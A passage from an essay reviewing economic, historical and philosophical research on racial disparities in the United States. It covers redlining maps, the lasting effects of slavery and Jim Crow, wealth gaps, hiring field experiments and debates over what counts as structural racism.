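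The managers knew the earlier study had found a difference in treatment, yet they still marked applicants down for lacking experience. To find out why such information does not help more, Bohren and colleagues ran an online experiment with made-up, randomly assigned groups. They asked 300 people to predict how many tasks others had completed, using scores that the researchers had raised by about a point for one group and lowered by about a point for the other. Participants who couldn't see a worker's group predicted 0.85 fewer tasks for the disadvantaged group. Those who could see it, and knew exactly how the researchers had skewed the scores, still predicted 0.46 fewer.

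Another 400 people saw only the predictions the uninformed participants had made. Telling them which group each worker belonged to did not shrink the gap, which was 1.04 tasks, compared with 0.95 for those who could not see the groups. Nobody could have arrived with a prejudice about these groups. People seem to take a bad score as a sign of poor work even when they know someone has tampered with it.

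A fair employer can also end up with a pay gap because another employer is discriminating at the same time. In another experiment, 100 participants chose how much work to do for two companies, one of which paid members of one group less for the same work. Participants chose to do less work when they were in that group. The other company paid by results and ignored the groups, but on average it paid that group 12 cents less, a gap of about 20%.

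As with the Duke Power diplomas, the result depends on whom the researcher counts as equally qualified. If the researcher counts everyone as equally qualified, all of the disparity except the direct part counts as systemic, including any part unrelated to discrimination. McMillon still considers this definition much narrower than the ones other social scientists use, and would define systemic discrimination by how the effects of an injustice grow.

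Some economists have also modelled discrimination without prejudice as a social norm. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a model in which people form business partnerships only within their own group because they expect the group to shun them if they partner with outsiders. They need not dislike anyone, so the model has no racists in the everyday sense, but people in it still act unfairly by turning others away because of race.

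### Where the gap starts, and who escapes it

Bonilla-Silva infers present discrimination from lasting gaps. These models weaken that inference, since a segregated society could keep an old gap open without any present discrimination. They cannot show how much of today's gap is inherited, which takes data on actual families, schools and employers.

The models also don't explain which group ends up behind. Onuchic makes a similar point about economic theories of discrimination in general, which do little to explain why people single out one group and not another. The explanation has to come from history, and the choice of starting point matters. Roithmayr starts with Jim Crow, and her reviewer asks why she did not start with slavery.

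A harder problem is that some groups caught up. According to the review, American housing covenants also excluded Armenians, Jews, Persians, Syrians, Mexicans and Asians, which raises the question of why Roithmayr selects Black and Latino Americans for redress. Loury (2021), in *The Bias Narrative versus the Development Narrative*, asks how anyone can expect races to be represented in proportion to their numbers when some groups, perhaps Asians and Jews, are heavily overrepresented.

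Bowles, Loury and Sethi's model can account for this. In the model, a group catches up if it mixes enough with others or starts with enough skilled members, as in the last row of the table. A group whose immigrants arrived with an education would start with more skilled members and have skills to pass on. But if researchers look for these advantages only after a group has succeeded, they can explain any outcome. To test the model, they would have to measure how segregated and how skilled each group was when the barriers fell, and use that to predict which groups would catch up. If a highly segregated group with few skilled members had caught up as quickly as the others, that would count heavily against the model.

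## How much of today's gaps comes from the past, and how much from people deciding now?

Loury and Roithmayr explain how an old gap could last without new discrimination, but the American gaps may have lasted for other reasons. To find out, economists compare families or neighbourhoods that were much alike except in how the law treated them, and check whether the resulting difference remains. They can study discrimination today with experiments, such as sending employers fictitious job applications and counting the replies.

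### The redlining maps

Redlining means refusing mortgages to whole neighbourhoods, often because of who lives there. The name probably comes from maps that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency, drew of 239 cities in the late 1930s. The agency had refinanced about a million mortgages for struggling homeowners during the Depression, and it wanted a standard way to judge the risk of lending in each district. With help from local estate agents and lenders, it graded neighbourhoods from A (green) to D (red). The assessors openly considered race. On the form for one red district in Tacoma, Washington, the assessor wrote that it might have been a "low yellow", the grade above, but for its Black residents and "low class Foreign families".

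Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, followed neighbourhoods on 149 of the maps through the censuses from 1910 to 2010, looking at homes within a quarter of a mile of a border between two grades. Before the maps were drawn, the Black share of residents was higher on the D side than on the C side, by 3 percentage points in 1910 and 7 in 1930, so simply comparing the two sides would be misleading.

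They laid a grid over each city and gave most weight to grid lines that the agency had not used as borders, but whose two sides had been drifting apart up to 1930 in the same way as the two sides of the real borders. Along these grid lines, the racial gap had closed by 1960. Along the real borders it kept growing, and by 1970 it was 11 points wider than would be expected from the grid lines. By 2010 this excess had shrunk to about 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

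They got broadly similar results from borders that looked arbitrary, such as those drawn because staff had to close off a shape somewhere. They also compared cities just above and just below 40,000 people, the minimum size the agency set for mapping a city. They estimate that the maps explain 15% to 30% of the difference between C and D districts in home ownership and in the share of residents who were Black from 1950 to 1980, and 40% of the difference in house values. The maps also hurt C districts that bordered B districts, though almost no Black people had lived in either, so some of the losses must have fallen on white homeowners.

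Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023), in *The HOLC Maps*, think the maps mostly recorded differences that already existed. If estate agents could tell which neighbourhoods were about to decline, they would have had good reason to draw borders there and not along the other grid lines, which would make those lines a poor comparison. Fishback and colleagues matched almost 300,000 addresses across the 1930 and 1940 censuses in nine of the ten largest cities. In 1930, house prices were already 9% lower on the D side of a future border than on the C side.

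Fishback and colleagues also tested whether the agency marked districts down for being Black. If it had, the Black districts coloured red should have been better off than the white ones, since some would have deserved a C, but they were poorer. The one sign of bias was an unusual number of Black households just inside the borders of the red areas. Moving every border 100 metres inward would remove about 20% of Black households from the red areas, but also 37% of white ones. They conclude that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in red areas.

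The two sets of percentages conflict less than they seem to. Aaronson and colleagues estimate how much the maps later changed neighbourhoods, while Fishback and colleagues estimate how much prejudice distorted the maps. Even if the agency's assessors judged a district's risk accurately, their map could have made that risk worse if lenders used it to refuse loans, because a district that cannot get credit will decline further.

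It is harder to establish whether lenders used the maps. HOLC had made 90% of its own loans before mapping began, and it limited the number of copies, although some local lenders and estate agents had helped to draw the maps. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) puts most of the blame on the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured private mortgages. Using more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, it finds that HOLC lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the FHA largely excluded Black borrowers and inner-city districts from the start. In Baltimore, only 25 Black households got FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940.

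Congress had told the FHA to insure only "economically sound" loans, and FHA officials took that as a reason to avoid neighbourhoods whose racial make-up might change. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) finds that their practices hardly changed once the HOLC maps existed. According to another Chicago Fed brief, on the border research, however, the FHA certainly received the maps and may have used them. The FHA's own maps no longer exist, so researchers cannot repeat the border comparison with them, which is partly why they have concentrated on the HOLC maps.

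Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024), in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, reach a conclusion between those of the two camps. They trained an algorithm on the real maps to grade neighbourhoods as HOLC had, and it matched HOLC's grade for over 90% of the neighbourhoods held back for testing. They then predicted the grades that neighbourhoods in unmapped cities would have received, and compared those neighbourhoods with similar ones in mapped cities. A red grade had lowered house prices by 1940, and the effect lasted until the early 1980s, but they could not detect it in present-day cities. *Sorting or Siting?*, an undated paper that uses predicted grades in a similar way, finds a longer-lasting effect on segregation, especially in low-income neighbourhoods.

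These designs isolate the effect of one set of maps, but not the effect of racial discrimination in lending, because every American city in the 1930s had such discrimination and none could serve as a comparison. They also track places rather than the people who move away. If a bank refused a Black family a mortgage in 1950, the family missed the later rise in house prices, and its grandchildren may be poorer for it wherever they live. House prices on the two sides of a border can therefore become equal again long before the families' wealth does.

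Federal public housing may have changed neighbourhoods for longer than federal maps did. *Building Segregation* (Bressler 2025) tracks more than a million public housing units built between 1935 and 1973. The projects raised the Black share of the surrounding population by a large and lasting amount and lowered incomes and rents, although officials had meant to clear slums.

### Families freed before and after the Civil War

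Family records avoid the problem of people moving. *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress after Slavery* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2024) compares Black families who were free before the Civil War with those who were still enslaved when it began. About 400,000 of the 4.4 million Black Americans in 1860 were free, and the average free family had been free for 50 to 65 years by then. Among Black Americans, the censuses of 1850 and 1860 listed only free people by name, so a family that appears there was free before the war. Althoff and Reichardt linked these families to later censuses up to 1940, then used death records to find the neighbourhoods where people lived in old age, and surnames to connect families to credit bureau data from 2023.

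Descendants of people enslaved until the Civil War still have less education, income and wealth than descendants of people who were free earlier. This gap is almost half as large as the one between Black and white Americans, and it has narrowed much more slowly than one would expect from how quickly families usually move up or down.

Families who stayed in slavery longest mostly lived in the Lower South, the states from South Carolina to Texas, which later passed the harshest Jim Crow laws. Once Althoff and Reichardt accounted for where a family's ancestors had lived, it no longer mattered by 1940 whether those ancestors had been free before the Civil War. Slavery's direct effect on family fortunes therefore does not seem to explain the gap between families freed by the war and those freed earlier.

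Comparing families across state borders helps separate the effect of Jim Crow from that of climate or farming. By 1940, Black families freed in Louisiana had 1.2 fewer years of education than those freed a few miles away in Texas. Such gaps appeared only around 1880, as Jim Crow took hold, and only where one state's regime was harsher than its neighbour's. White families on the two sides did equally well. Differences in climate or farming would probably have affected white families too, and would have shown up before 1880. Schools are a likely channel, since 283 Jim Crow laws, a third of the total, concerned education, and Black schools were markedly worse on the harsher side.

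The border evidence is stronger than the comparison between free and enslaved families, because enslaved people had no say in which side of a border they lived on. Early freedom may have come with other advantages, since slaveholders in the Lower South often freed their own children or people they favoured.

The results partly support Bonilla-Silva on the period up to the 1960s, because most of the lasting harm came from new laws rather than the lingering effects of slavery. But slavery determined which families those laws reached, so the harm depended on both.

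A rough estimate from these findings is that about two-fifths of the Black-white gap would disappear if every Black family had done as well as the descendants of those free before the war. This assumes that descendants of families free before the war and of families enslaved until then make up the same shares of the Black population as those families did in 1860. The two-fifths reflects the effects of later freedom and heavier exposure to Jim Crow. The method cannot explain the other three-fifths because it compares Black families only with each other. It therefore misses any harm that slavery or later discrimination did to all of them alike, as well as anything unrelated to either.

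### The wealth gap since 1860

One would expect the past to matter most for wealth, since people can inherit it. *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents the first continuous series of Black and white wealth from 1860 to 2020, based on censuses, Southern tax records and household surveys. On the eve of the Civil War, white Americans had nearly 60 times as much wealth per person as Black Americans, most of whom the law treated as property. The ratio fell to 10 to 1 by 1920 and 7 to 1 by the 1950s. It is now about 6 to 1, while white incomes are about twice Black incomes.

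Derenoncourt and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if Black and white Americans had saved at the same rate and made the same capital gains ever since Emancipation. The ratio today would still be 3 to 1. They attribute this mainly to the difference in starting wealth. Their calculation rests on a simple rule for how a group's wealth grows:

wealth next year = (1 + *q*) × (wealth this year + *s* × income)

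Here *s* is the share of income saved and *q* is the yearly rate of capital gains. They define equal conditions as equal *s* and equal *q*, but incomes can still differ. Some of the remaining 3 to 1 gap could therefore come from lower Black incomes.

Suppose, for example, that both groups save 5% of their income, capital gains are 1% a year and incomes grow by 2% a year. The richer group starts with wealth worth about five years' income. The table shows the ratio of its wealth to the poorer group's after 150 years.

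| Wealth ratio at the start | Poorer group's income | Wealth ratio after 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 1 | Same as the richer group's | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | Half the richer group's | 1.6 to 1 |
| 60 to 1 | Half the richer group's | 2.6 to 1 |

Unequal starting wealth and unequal incomes together widen the gap by more than the sum of their separate effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the final gap between them. Which matters more also depends on capital gains. If these were 2% a year instead of 1%, the unequal start alone would leave a wealth ratio of 1.6 to 1, and unequal incomes alone would leave a ratio of 1.4 to 1. The early lead would fade more slowly because old wealth would keep pace with incomes.

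Marein (2025), in *Do past wealth gaps explain modern inequality?*, doubts that starting wealth can matter as much as Derenoncourt and colleagues believe. They treat white Americans as one family passing its wealth down. But about 30 million Europeans arrived between 1850 and 1924, and by 1920 about 47% of white 50-year-olds were not descended from the country's white population of 1850. Most of the newcomers were poor. Among those who showed their money to immigration officials between 1899 and 1903, 87% of Jews and 93% of southern Italians had less than $30, about $1,050 in 2024 prices.

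Marein found that by the late twentieth century, wealth did not differ significantly between Americans of southern or eastern European descent and those whose ancestors had come from north-western Europe, mostly earlier. Marein's version of the growth rule can reproduce this if the immigrants earned as much as other white workers and saved somewhat more.

*Politically Incorrect Paper of the Day* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concludes from this that gaps in income or saving are the most likely explanation of the racial wealth gap. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't explain why Black incomes were lower. Marein's explanation is that European immigrants had opportunities that Black Americans did not. If so, the immigrants' success is evidence against inherited poverty as the main cause, but it doesn't show how much discrimination after 1865 contributed. The comparison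 also has a weakness, because people who emigrate for work may differ from those who stay at home in ways that help them save and earn.

Later research on remedies points to the same conclusion. In *The Dynamics of the Racial Wealth Gap*, Aliprantis, Carroll and Young (2026) modelled successive generations of Black and white households and found that a one-time transfer of wealth would have only a temporary effect unless earnings also became equal. Derenoncourt and colleagues agree that the effect of a transfer alone would fade, but think it would narrow the gap fastest. The two groups disagree mainly about how long the fading takes, and by their own figures it can take more than a century.

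The racial wealth gap has been widening again since the 1980s, and this could happen without anyone discriminating now. According to Derenoncourt and colleagues, housing makes up almost two-thirds of what Black households own. They own little stock, and stock prices have risen about five times as much as house prices since 1950. Rising stock prices widen the gap because the gains go to people who already own stock, whatever their race.

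### Invented applicants and real employers

Unlike these studies, experiments with matched résumés test how people decide today. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications, under typically Black or typically white names, to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest U.S. companies. They applied to each company up to 1,000 times, so they could measure discrimination by individual employers as well as the average.

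Employers contacted roughly a quarter of all applicants, but applicants with Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with white names. A Black applicant would have to send about 44 applications to get as many replies as a white applicant gets from 40. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, while many others treated the two groups almost alike.

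Such uneven results suggest that something about a company or its industry matters, as Ray's theory of organisations would predict. Attitudes in society at large can't easily explain them, since these companies recruit from the same country. Gaps also tended to be smaller at companies that handled applicants more centrally, perhaps because local managers there had less room to follow their own preferences.

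In 2017 the sociologist Lincoln Quillian and three colleagues combined the results of the American field experiments on hiring in *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time*. In the 24 studies since 1989, white applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap for Black applicants had not narrowed in 25 years, though there was some sign that the gap for Latino applicants had.

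Kline, Rose and Walters found a much smaller gap than the 36%, but this does not show that discrimination has since fallen. They tested only very large companies, most of which have personnel departments and lawyers, while the earlier studies covered many kinds of employer. The trend over time is hard to judge for a similar reason, because each decade's experiments tested different jobs in different cities. Quillian's team adjusted for such differences where the studies recorded them.

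These experiments give the strongest evidence of direct discrimination, but they cover only a small part of working life. Most stop when an employer replies. Quillian and two colleagues later examined 12 experiments from several countries that continued to the job offer. Majority applicants received 53% more callbacks and 145% more offers than comparable minority applicants, so a study that stops at the callback may miss much of the discrimination. But an applicant who meets a biased employer can apply elsewhere, so a gap in replies does not translate directly into a gap in jobs or pay. Studies of advertised vacancies also leave out jobs that people find through friends.

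Matched résumés also miss the systemic discrimination that Bohren and colleagues set out to measure, because the researcher gives every applicant the same qualifications.

### When employers cannot see a criminal record

Laws about criminal records show how an inherited disparity and a present decision can affect each other. Many states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about convictions on the application form but let them ask later. Black men are more likely than white men to have a record, so the question works as a proxy for race. Supporters of the laws expected removing it to help Black applicants.

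For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, some before and some after laws there barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Among companies that had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed and 43% more afterward.

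The most likely explanation is that some employers who could no longer see applicants' criminal records began using race to guess who had one. Before the law, a Black applicant without a conviction could show that by ticking a box. Economists call such guessing statistical discrimination. It doesn't require hostility, but it is still direct discrimination. Consistent with this explanation, Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll found in an earlier study (2006) that employers who checked criminal records were more likely to hire Black workers, especially men.

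The effect on actual jobs is less certain. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, compared places that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that the laws cut employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. In 2024 Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in how that study had dated the laws. The result hardly changed in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had mainly used, but Burton and Wasser found no clear effect in a much larger one. Employers may have replied to fewer Black applicants without hiring many fewer, or the original estimate may have been partly due to chance.

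Nobody can sensibly divide the 43% between past and present. If Black and white men were equally likely to have a record, employers would have no statistical reason to guess by race. If employers did not guess, the difference in records would do less harm to Black men who have none. Ending either the difference in records or the guessing would remove much of the gap, so their separate contributions could easily add up to more than 100%.

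### Skills, family and place

The economist Thomas Sowell thinks both kinds of research rest on a mistaken assumption that groups would do about equally well if nobody discriminated. In *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018) he argues that success usually requires several things at once, such as schooling, good health and the right contacts. If a job requires five things and a person has a two-thirds chance of having each, the chance of having all five is about 13%. For people in another group with a 60% chance of each, it is about 8%. Modest differences in each requirement thus produce a large difference in how many people qualify, even if the employer doesn't discriminate.

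Sowell also points to family structure. The poverty rate among Black married couples has been below 10% every year since 1994, far lower than among Black Americans as a whole, and he doubts that racists treat married Black people any differently. This is a good argument against the idea that discrimination alone determines who is poor, but it is weaker evidence that marriage prevents poverty, because people with steady jobs are more likely to marry.

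The best-known evidence on skills comes from Derek Neal and William Johnson's *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences* (1996), which compared the wages of young adults who had taken the same test as teenagers, before most of them had started work. Differences in test scores accounted for the whole wage gap between Black and white women and most of the gap between Black and white men. If that is right, unequal pay for equally skilled Black and white workers contributed much less to the gap than whatever had happened to the workers as children.

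The study measures only the wages of people with jobs, however, so it misses Black men whom nobody would hire. Test scores also measure skills without showing how people acquired them. The border comparisons in the South show that governments once deliberately gave Black children worse schools, so low scores are partly the result of discrimination. People can therefore accept every number in the study and still disagree about whether differences in skill are an alternative to discrimination or an effect of it.

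Cross and Buccola (2024), in *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?*, propose a statistical method that can help a little here. It considers a person's traits in the order they arise and credits schooling, say, only with what earlier traits leave unexplained. This lets them divide systemic discrimination among channels such as education, income and household formation. But the method cannot correct for unmeasured causes, and it does not show whether a difference in schooling came from an unfair school board or from something else.

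*Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States* (Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren, Maggie Jones and Sonya Porter, 2020) links the census and tax records of some 20 million children to those of their parents. Among children whose parents had the same income, Black boys grew up to earn less than white boys, while Black girls earned about as much as white girls. The gap between boys remained within neighbourhoods, appearing in 99% of census tracts, which are areas of about 4,000 people.

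These results count against several common explanations. Differences in parents' marital status, education and wealth explained little of the gap between boys whose parents had equal incomes. Explanations based on inherited ability, or on skills that Black children fail to acquire at home, would have to account for why the gap affects sons and not daughters. The results also fit poorly with the simplest form of Loury's model, in which children with equally well-off parents and neighbours face the same odds, though boys on the same street may still have quite different friends.

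Evidence from neighbourhoods gives some support to Sowell's emphasis on family. Black boys did best in low-poverty areas where many Black fathers lived at home and white residents showed little racial bias on surveys and other measures. Fewer than 5% of Black children grew up in such areas. The number of Black fathers in the area mattered even for boys whose own father was absent. Boys who moved to better areas earlier in childhood did better as adults, which suggests that the areas themselves made a difference.

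Tax records don't show why the boys' paths diverge. Police, teachers and employers may treat Black boys worse than Black girls, or boys may respond differently to the same surroundings. But the records do offer some evidence about the role of the past. Parents' income is one of the main ways old disadvantages reach children, yet a large gap remains between Black and white men whose parents had the same income. Chetty and his colleagues estimated that the income gap between Black and white Americans would stay close to its present size if each race kept moving up and down the income scale at the rates they observed, so something in each generation was recreating the gap.

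Those rates have since changed. *Changing Opportunity* (2024), by Chetty and other colleagues, compared people born in 1978 with people born in 1992. Among those who grew up in low-income families, the earnings gap between white and Black adults shrank by about 30%, because Black adults in the later group earned more than those in the earlier group and white adults earned less. Both changes tracked employment among parents in the communities where these adults grew up, including parents other than their own.

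## Is it right to call this racism?

Even if economists could say how much of each gap comes from old laws and how much from present employers, people would still disagree about which parts to call racism. Philosophers and sociologists usually argue about the word in general terms, so it helps to try their definitions on one rule. Mississippi's delegates chose the crimes that cost people the vote in order to shut out Black voters, and clerks who may have no opinion about race now apply the list. In a hypothetical second state, delegates chose the same nine crimes because most involve dishonesty and they thought liars and cheats should not vote, which would also explain why they left out murder. Their list is still in force too, and Black residents lose the vote at three times the rate of others, as in Mississippi.

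### The rule written in malice

The philosopher J. L. A. Garcia gives "racism" one of its narrowest meanings. His essay "The Heart of Racism", which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racism in the Heart* (2014) quotes at length, treats racism as a vice. A racist wishes people ill because of their race, or cares too little about what happens to them because of it. Believing that a race is inferior does not by itself make someone racist, though Garcia thinks people with such beliefs are likely to have the ill will too. On his account, an institution is racist only if somebody's ill will has shaped what it does.

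Mississippi's list still counts as racist under this definition, even though the delegates are dead. Garcia says that institutional racism seems able to continue after individual racism has largely died out. His example is officials who "uncomprehendingly" carry out policies that others designed to put a race at a disadvantage. He also doubts that such a policy must keep doing harm to count as racist. A clerk who strikes a forger off the rolls does something racist in an extended sense, because the people whose orders he follows acted from malice, but Garcia does not think him as blameworthy as they were.

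The sociologist Robert Miles complained that others used the word "racism" too freely, but he reached a similar conclusion in his 1989 book *Racism*. He allowed the term "institutional racism" for exclusionary practices that grew out of racist ideas people no longer use to defend them. Mississippi's list closely fits that description.

The philosopher Tommie Shelby would also call the list racist, but for a different reason. He defines racism as an ideology, a set of widely held, misleading beliefs about race that help sustain an unjust order. Shelby objects that Garcia cannot identify racial hatred without referring to what the hater believes, and that Garcia's account misses people who take part in oppression without ill will.

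### The same rule without the malice

Garcia would not call the second state's list racist, however many people it kept from voting. In *Is Affirmative Action Racist?*, Cabezas reports Garcia's argument that people who speak of "racist outcomes" confuse racism with the effects of past racism, which is like confusing a war with its aftermath. The philosopher Lawrence Blum would probably agree. According to a review of his book *I'm Not a Racist, But*, he counts as racism only antipathy toward a racial group or a belief that it is inferior.

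Legislators who learn what the list does and leave it alone are harder to judge. Matthew (2022), in *Against ‘institutional racism’*, largely sides with Garcia but allows that a neutral rule may be racist if the people responsible for it would have responded differently had it hurt another race. This is hard to establish, but researchers can look at how the same people handled complaints from each group. Duke Power, for example, relaxed its diploma rule after white coal handlers asked for a way out of their department, although it made the same offer to Black labourers.

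Under Shelby's theory, we can call the second list racist without looking into anyone's motives. He calls an institution *intrinsically* racist if racism has shaped its goals, its rules or the way its staff apply them. It is *extrinsically* racist if its neutral policies perpetuate the effects of racist acts and "thereby encourage racist attitudes and stereotypes". If the police or courts in the second state have treated Black people unfairly, the list also takes the vote from those unfairly convicted. It makes Black people more prominent among those the state has declared unfit to vote, which could strengthen the stereotype that they are criminals.

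The philosopher Sally Haslanger pays still less attention to how a rule began. Her *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements* (2017) defines racism as a web of unjust practices, held together by racial meanings and stereotypes that people absorb from their culture. Whether one practice is unjust can depend on the others around it. She imagines a city that can afford six public swimming pools. Spacing them evenly, which looks fair on its own, would be unfair if poor families are crowded into tower blocks in the south-east and many houses in the north have their own pools. In the same way, the second state's list might be harmless where schools, police and courts treat everyone alike, but part of a racist system where they don't. If the two states are otherwise the same, Haslanger has no reason to judge their lists differently.

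Cabezas thinks that Shelby's definition is too broad. Research on white attitudes suggests that affirmative action leads many white people to resent Black people and think worse of them. If a policy is racist because it encourages such views, Cabezas argues, then affirmative action is racist, which he considers absurd. But Shelby's definition seems to avoid this objection, because it also requires that the policy perpetuate the effects of past racism, and affirmative action is meant to reduce them.

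Cabezas proposes to reverse the connection, so that an extrinsically racist institution is one that racist ideas help to sustain. Whether the second state's list is racist would then depend on why its voters accept it. It is racist if they accept it because they think of Black people as criminals, but probably not if they would accept the same losses for any group. Matthew would ask the legislators a very similar question, though the two philosophers are on opposite sides of the dispute.

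### Does the wider sense do harm?

Miles used the term "conceptual inflation" for the stretching of the word "racism". Cabezas, in *Is Conceptual Inflation a Problem for a Theory of Institutional Racism?*, sorts the complaints into three kinds. Critics say that a wider sense of the word confuses our moral judgments, makes people of different races less able to talk to each other, and explains less.

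Blum objects on moral grounds that if people call everything that goes wrong between races racism, the word will no longer shock anyone. He wants a larger vocabulary that treats racial injustice, insensitivity and ignorance as serious wrongs in their own right, so that people can condemn something without having to call it racism. The second list could then be a racial injustice without being racist.

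Whether the word "racism" has lost its force depends on how listeners respond to it, so an argument about definitions cannot settle the question. *Conceptual Inflation* distinguishes complaints about a word's range from complaints about its intensity, and notes that each would need different evidence. For example, an experimenter could present the same accusation of racism to people who had just heard the word used loosely and to people who had not, then compare their reactions. The narrow sense of the word may also have a drawback. Cabezas cites the philosopher Grant Silva, who argues that if racism means hatred, white people can benefit from racial inequality while regarding racism as somebody else's problem.

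The complaint about explanation is more serious. Miles, quoted by Matthew, says that defining racism by its consequences "absolves the analyst" from working out how the disadvantage comes about. Loïc Wacquant, a sociologist who has long studied the American ghetto and prison, thinks the phrase "structural racism" has this effect. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Racial Domination* (2024), the term promises much and delivers little because it is ambiguous, and it may even hamper the fight against racial inequality.

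The abstract of *Para uma analítica da dominação racial* (2025), a Portuguese version of one of Wacquant's essays, proposes dropping "racism" as a term of analysis. Wacquant would replace it with a set of separate processes: sorting people into racial categories, discrimination, segregation, confinement and violence. The abstract adds that the search for origins leads researchers to look for victims and perpetrators when they should be looking for mechanisms. Wacquant would probably not much care which of the two lists deserved to be called racist. His advice would turn attention from the conventions to how a person loses the vote today, through the arrest, the charge, the plea and the clerk's file.

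His objection holds against people who use the phrase and stop there. Someone who attributes the gap in tax audits to structural racism has not yet found out that the audit programme targets the wrong kind of mistake. But people can use the phrase and still look for causes. The philosopher Amelia Wirts, who wants to call the American criminal justice system racist, says that an account of what this means should help to explain why the system harms Black people disproportionately. Haslanger likewise names practices, such as residential segregation and biased hiring, that researchers can study one at a time.

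### What can a disparity prove?

A disparity shows that two groups differ or that others treat them differently, but many causes can produce the same gap, so the gap alone cannot identify the cause. Black Mississippians might lose the vote more often because the police arrest them more often for the same conduct, because poverty leads to more thefts where they live, or for both reasons.

The historian Ibram X. Kendi disagrees. According to Matthew, Kendi argues that racial inequality can mean only that something is wrong with the group that is behind or that discrimination is holding it back, so anyone who believes that races are equal must conclude that discrimination is the cause. Matthew replies that other explanations are possible, including culture, geography and age. He grants that cultural differences often result from oppression, but not that they always do.

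Matthew's other examples are rules and events that widen a racial gap without being wrong in themselves. A small asteroid might destroy the part of town where a disadvantaged race lives. "Ban the box" laws seem to have widened the racial gap in callbacks that their supporters hoped to narrow, and it would be odd to call the laws racist for that. The second example is a weaker objection to Kendi's view than to a definition based on effects, because the most likely cause of the wider gap was discrimination by employers, though not by the legislators.

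A defender could say that only a rule that perpetuates past injustice is racist. Matthew answers with the example of Sally, whom an unjust system sends to bad primary schools. She earns a place at a demanding secondary school and falls further behind because it marks everyone by the same high standard. The marking perpetuates the injustice but does not seem unjust in itself, let alone racist. If it were racist, he argues, almost any standard that people now think racial justice requires could turn out to be racist later. For example, hiring the best-qualified applicant was once considered enlightened.

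Most philosophers who defend the wider sense require more than the gap itself. Shelby and Cabezas require a link to racist ideas, and Haslanger requires a web of unjust practices. Loury makes a more modest claim, which Matthew accepts. Loury says that nobody can trace in detail how past events led to present inequalities, but that a history of oppression should still create a presumption against indifference to them. On this view, a legislator who sees the voting gap doesn't have to conclude that racism caused it, but he should find out what alternative rules would do.

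### Responsibility without guilt

Calling something racist usually means somebody has done wrong, but the second list has no obvious wrongdoer. Estlund (2020) calls this "the culprit problem" and asks how something can be wrong without any culprits.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known answer. *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), a reprint of a much older essay, attributes a good deal of oppression to the everyday assumptions and reactions of well-meaning people and to the ordinary working of markets and bureaucracies. Her last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), describes Sandy, a single mother who loses her flat when the owner sells the building. She needs to live near her work, there are few flats she can afford, and the landlord of the one she finds wants three months' rent in advance. Sandy may become homeless even though every landlord and agent has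 obeyed the law and treated her decently.

Young concluded that Sandy's case needs a different idea of responsibility from the courts'. A court looks back to find who did the harm, and finding one person guilty usually clears the others. Young's idea of responsibility is forward-looking and applies to everyone whose actions help keep the structure going. They are not guilty, but they ought to join together to change it. How much each should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and whether they can act together.

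In the second state, this would place most of the responsibility on the legislators, who can propose an amendment, and little on the clerks. People who have lost the vote would share it too, because they have the strongest interest in change, though they have little power. The clerks could still do something. Marin argues in *Structural Responsibility* that actions can transform the structures they arise in because they take their social meaning from those structures. Mississippi publishes no reliable count of the people barred, and an official who published one would make the list harder to ignore.

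The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that people who have a duty to change something and neglect it for years cannot remain free of guilt. This seems right, and it matters particularly for old rules. Whatever one thinks of the legislators who inherited Mississippi's list in 1900, their successors have known since at least 1965 where it came from and have had time to act.

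Matthew worries that talk of structures excuses individuals in another way. He believes many people still discriminate against Black Americans and hide it, and he cites an experiment by the sociologist Maria Krysan in which white people gave less liberal answers about race when they had more privacy. He argues that each act of discrimination would still be wrong even if the state could cancel out all the effects, just as a theft is still wrong after someone has compensated the victim.

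Matthew also claims, less convincingly, that the cause nearest to an outcome, such as a manager who rejects an applicant, generally deserves priority in explaining it. At the Louisiana can factory, the nearest cause was the manager who applied the seniority rule, but any other manager who followed the rule would have laid off the same workers.

In *Social structure, narrative and explanation*, Haslanger (2015) gives a practical reason for not starting with individuals. She observes that people resent being blamed for problems much bigger than themselves, and that resentful people resist change. The anger in 1968 at the finding of "white racism" fits her point.

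### Britain's 2021 commission

The same dispute became a matter of government policy in Britain. In 2020, after the Black Lives Matter protests, Boris Johnson's government appointed a Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities under Tony Sewell, an education consultant. Its March 2021 report did not deny that racism existed, but said that Britain no longer had a system deliberately rigged against ethnic minorities, and that geography, family, class, culture and religion affected people's chances more than racism did.

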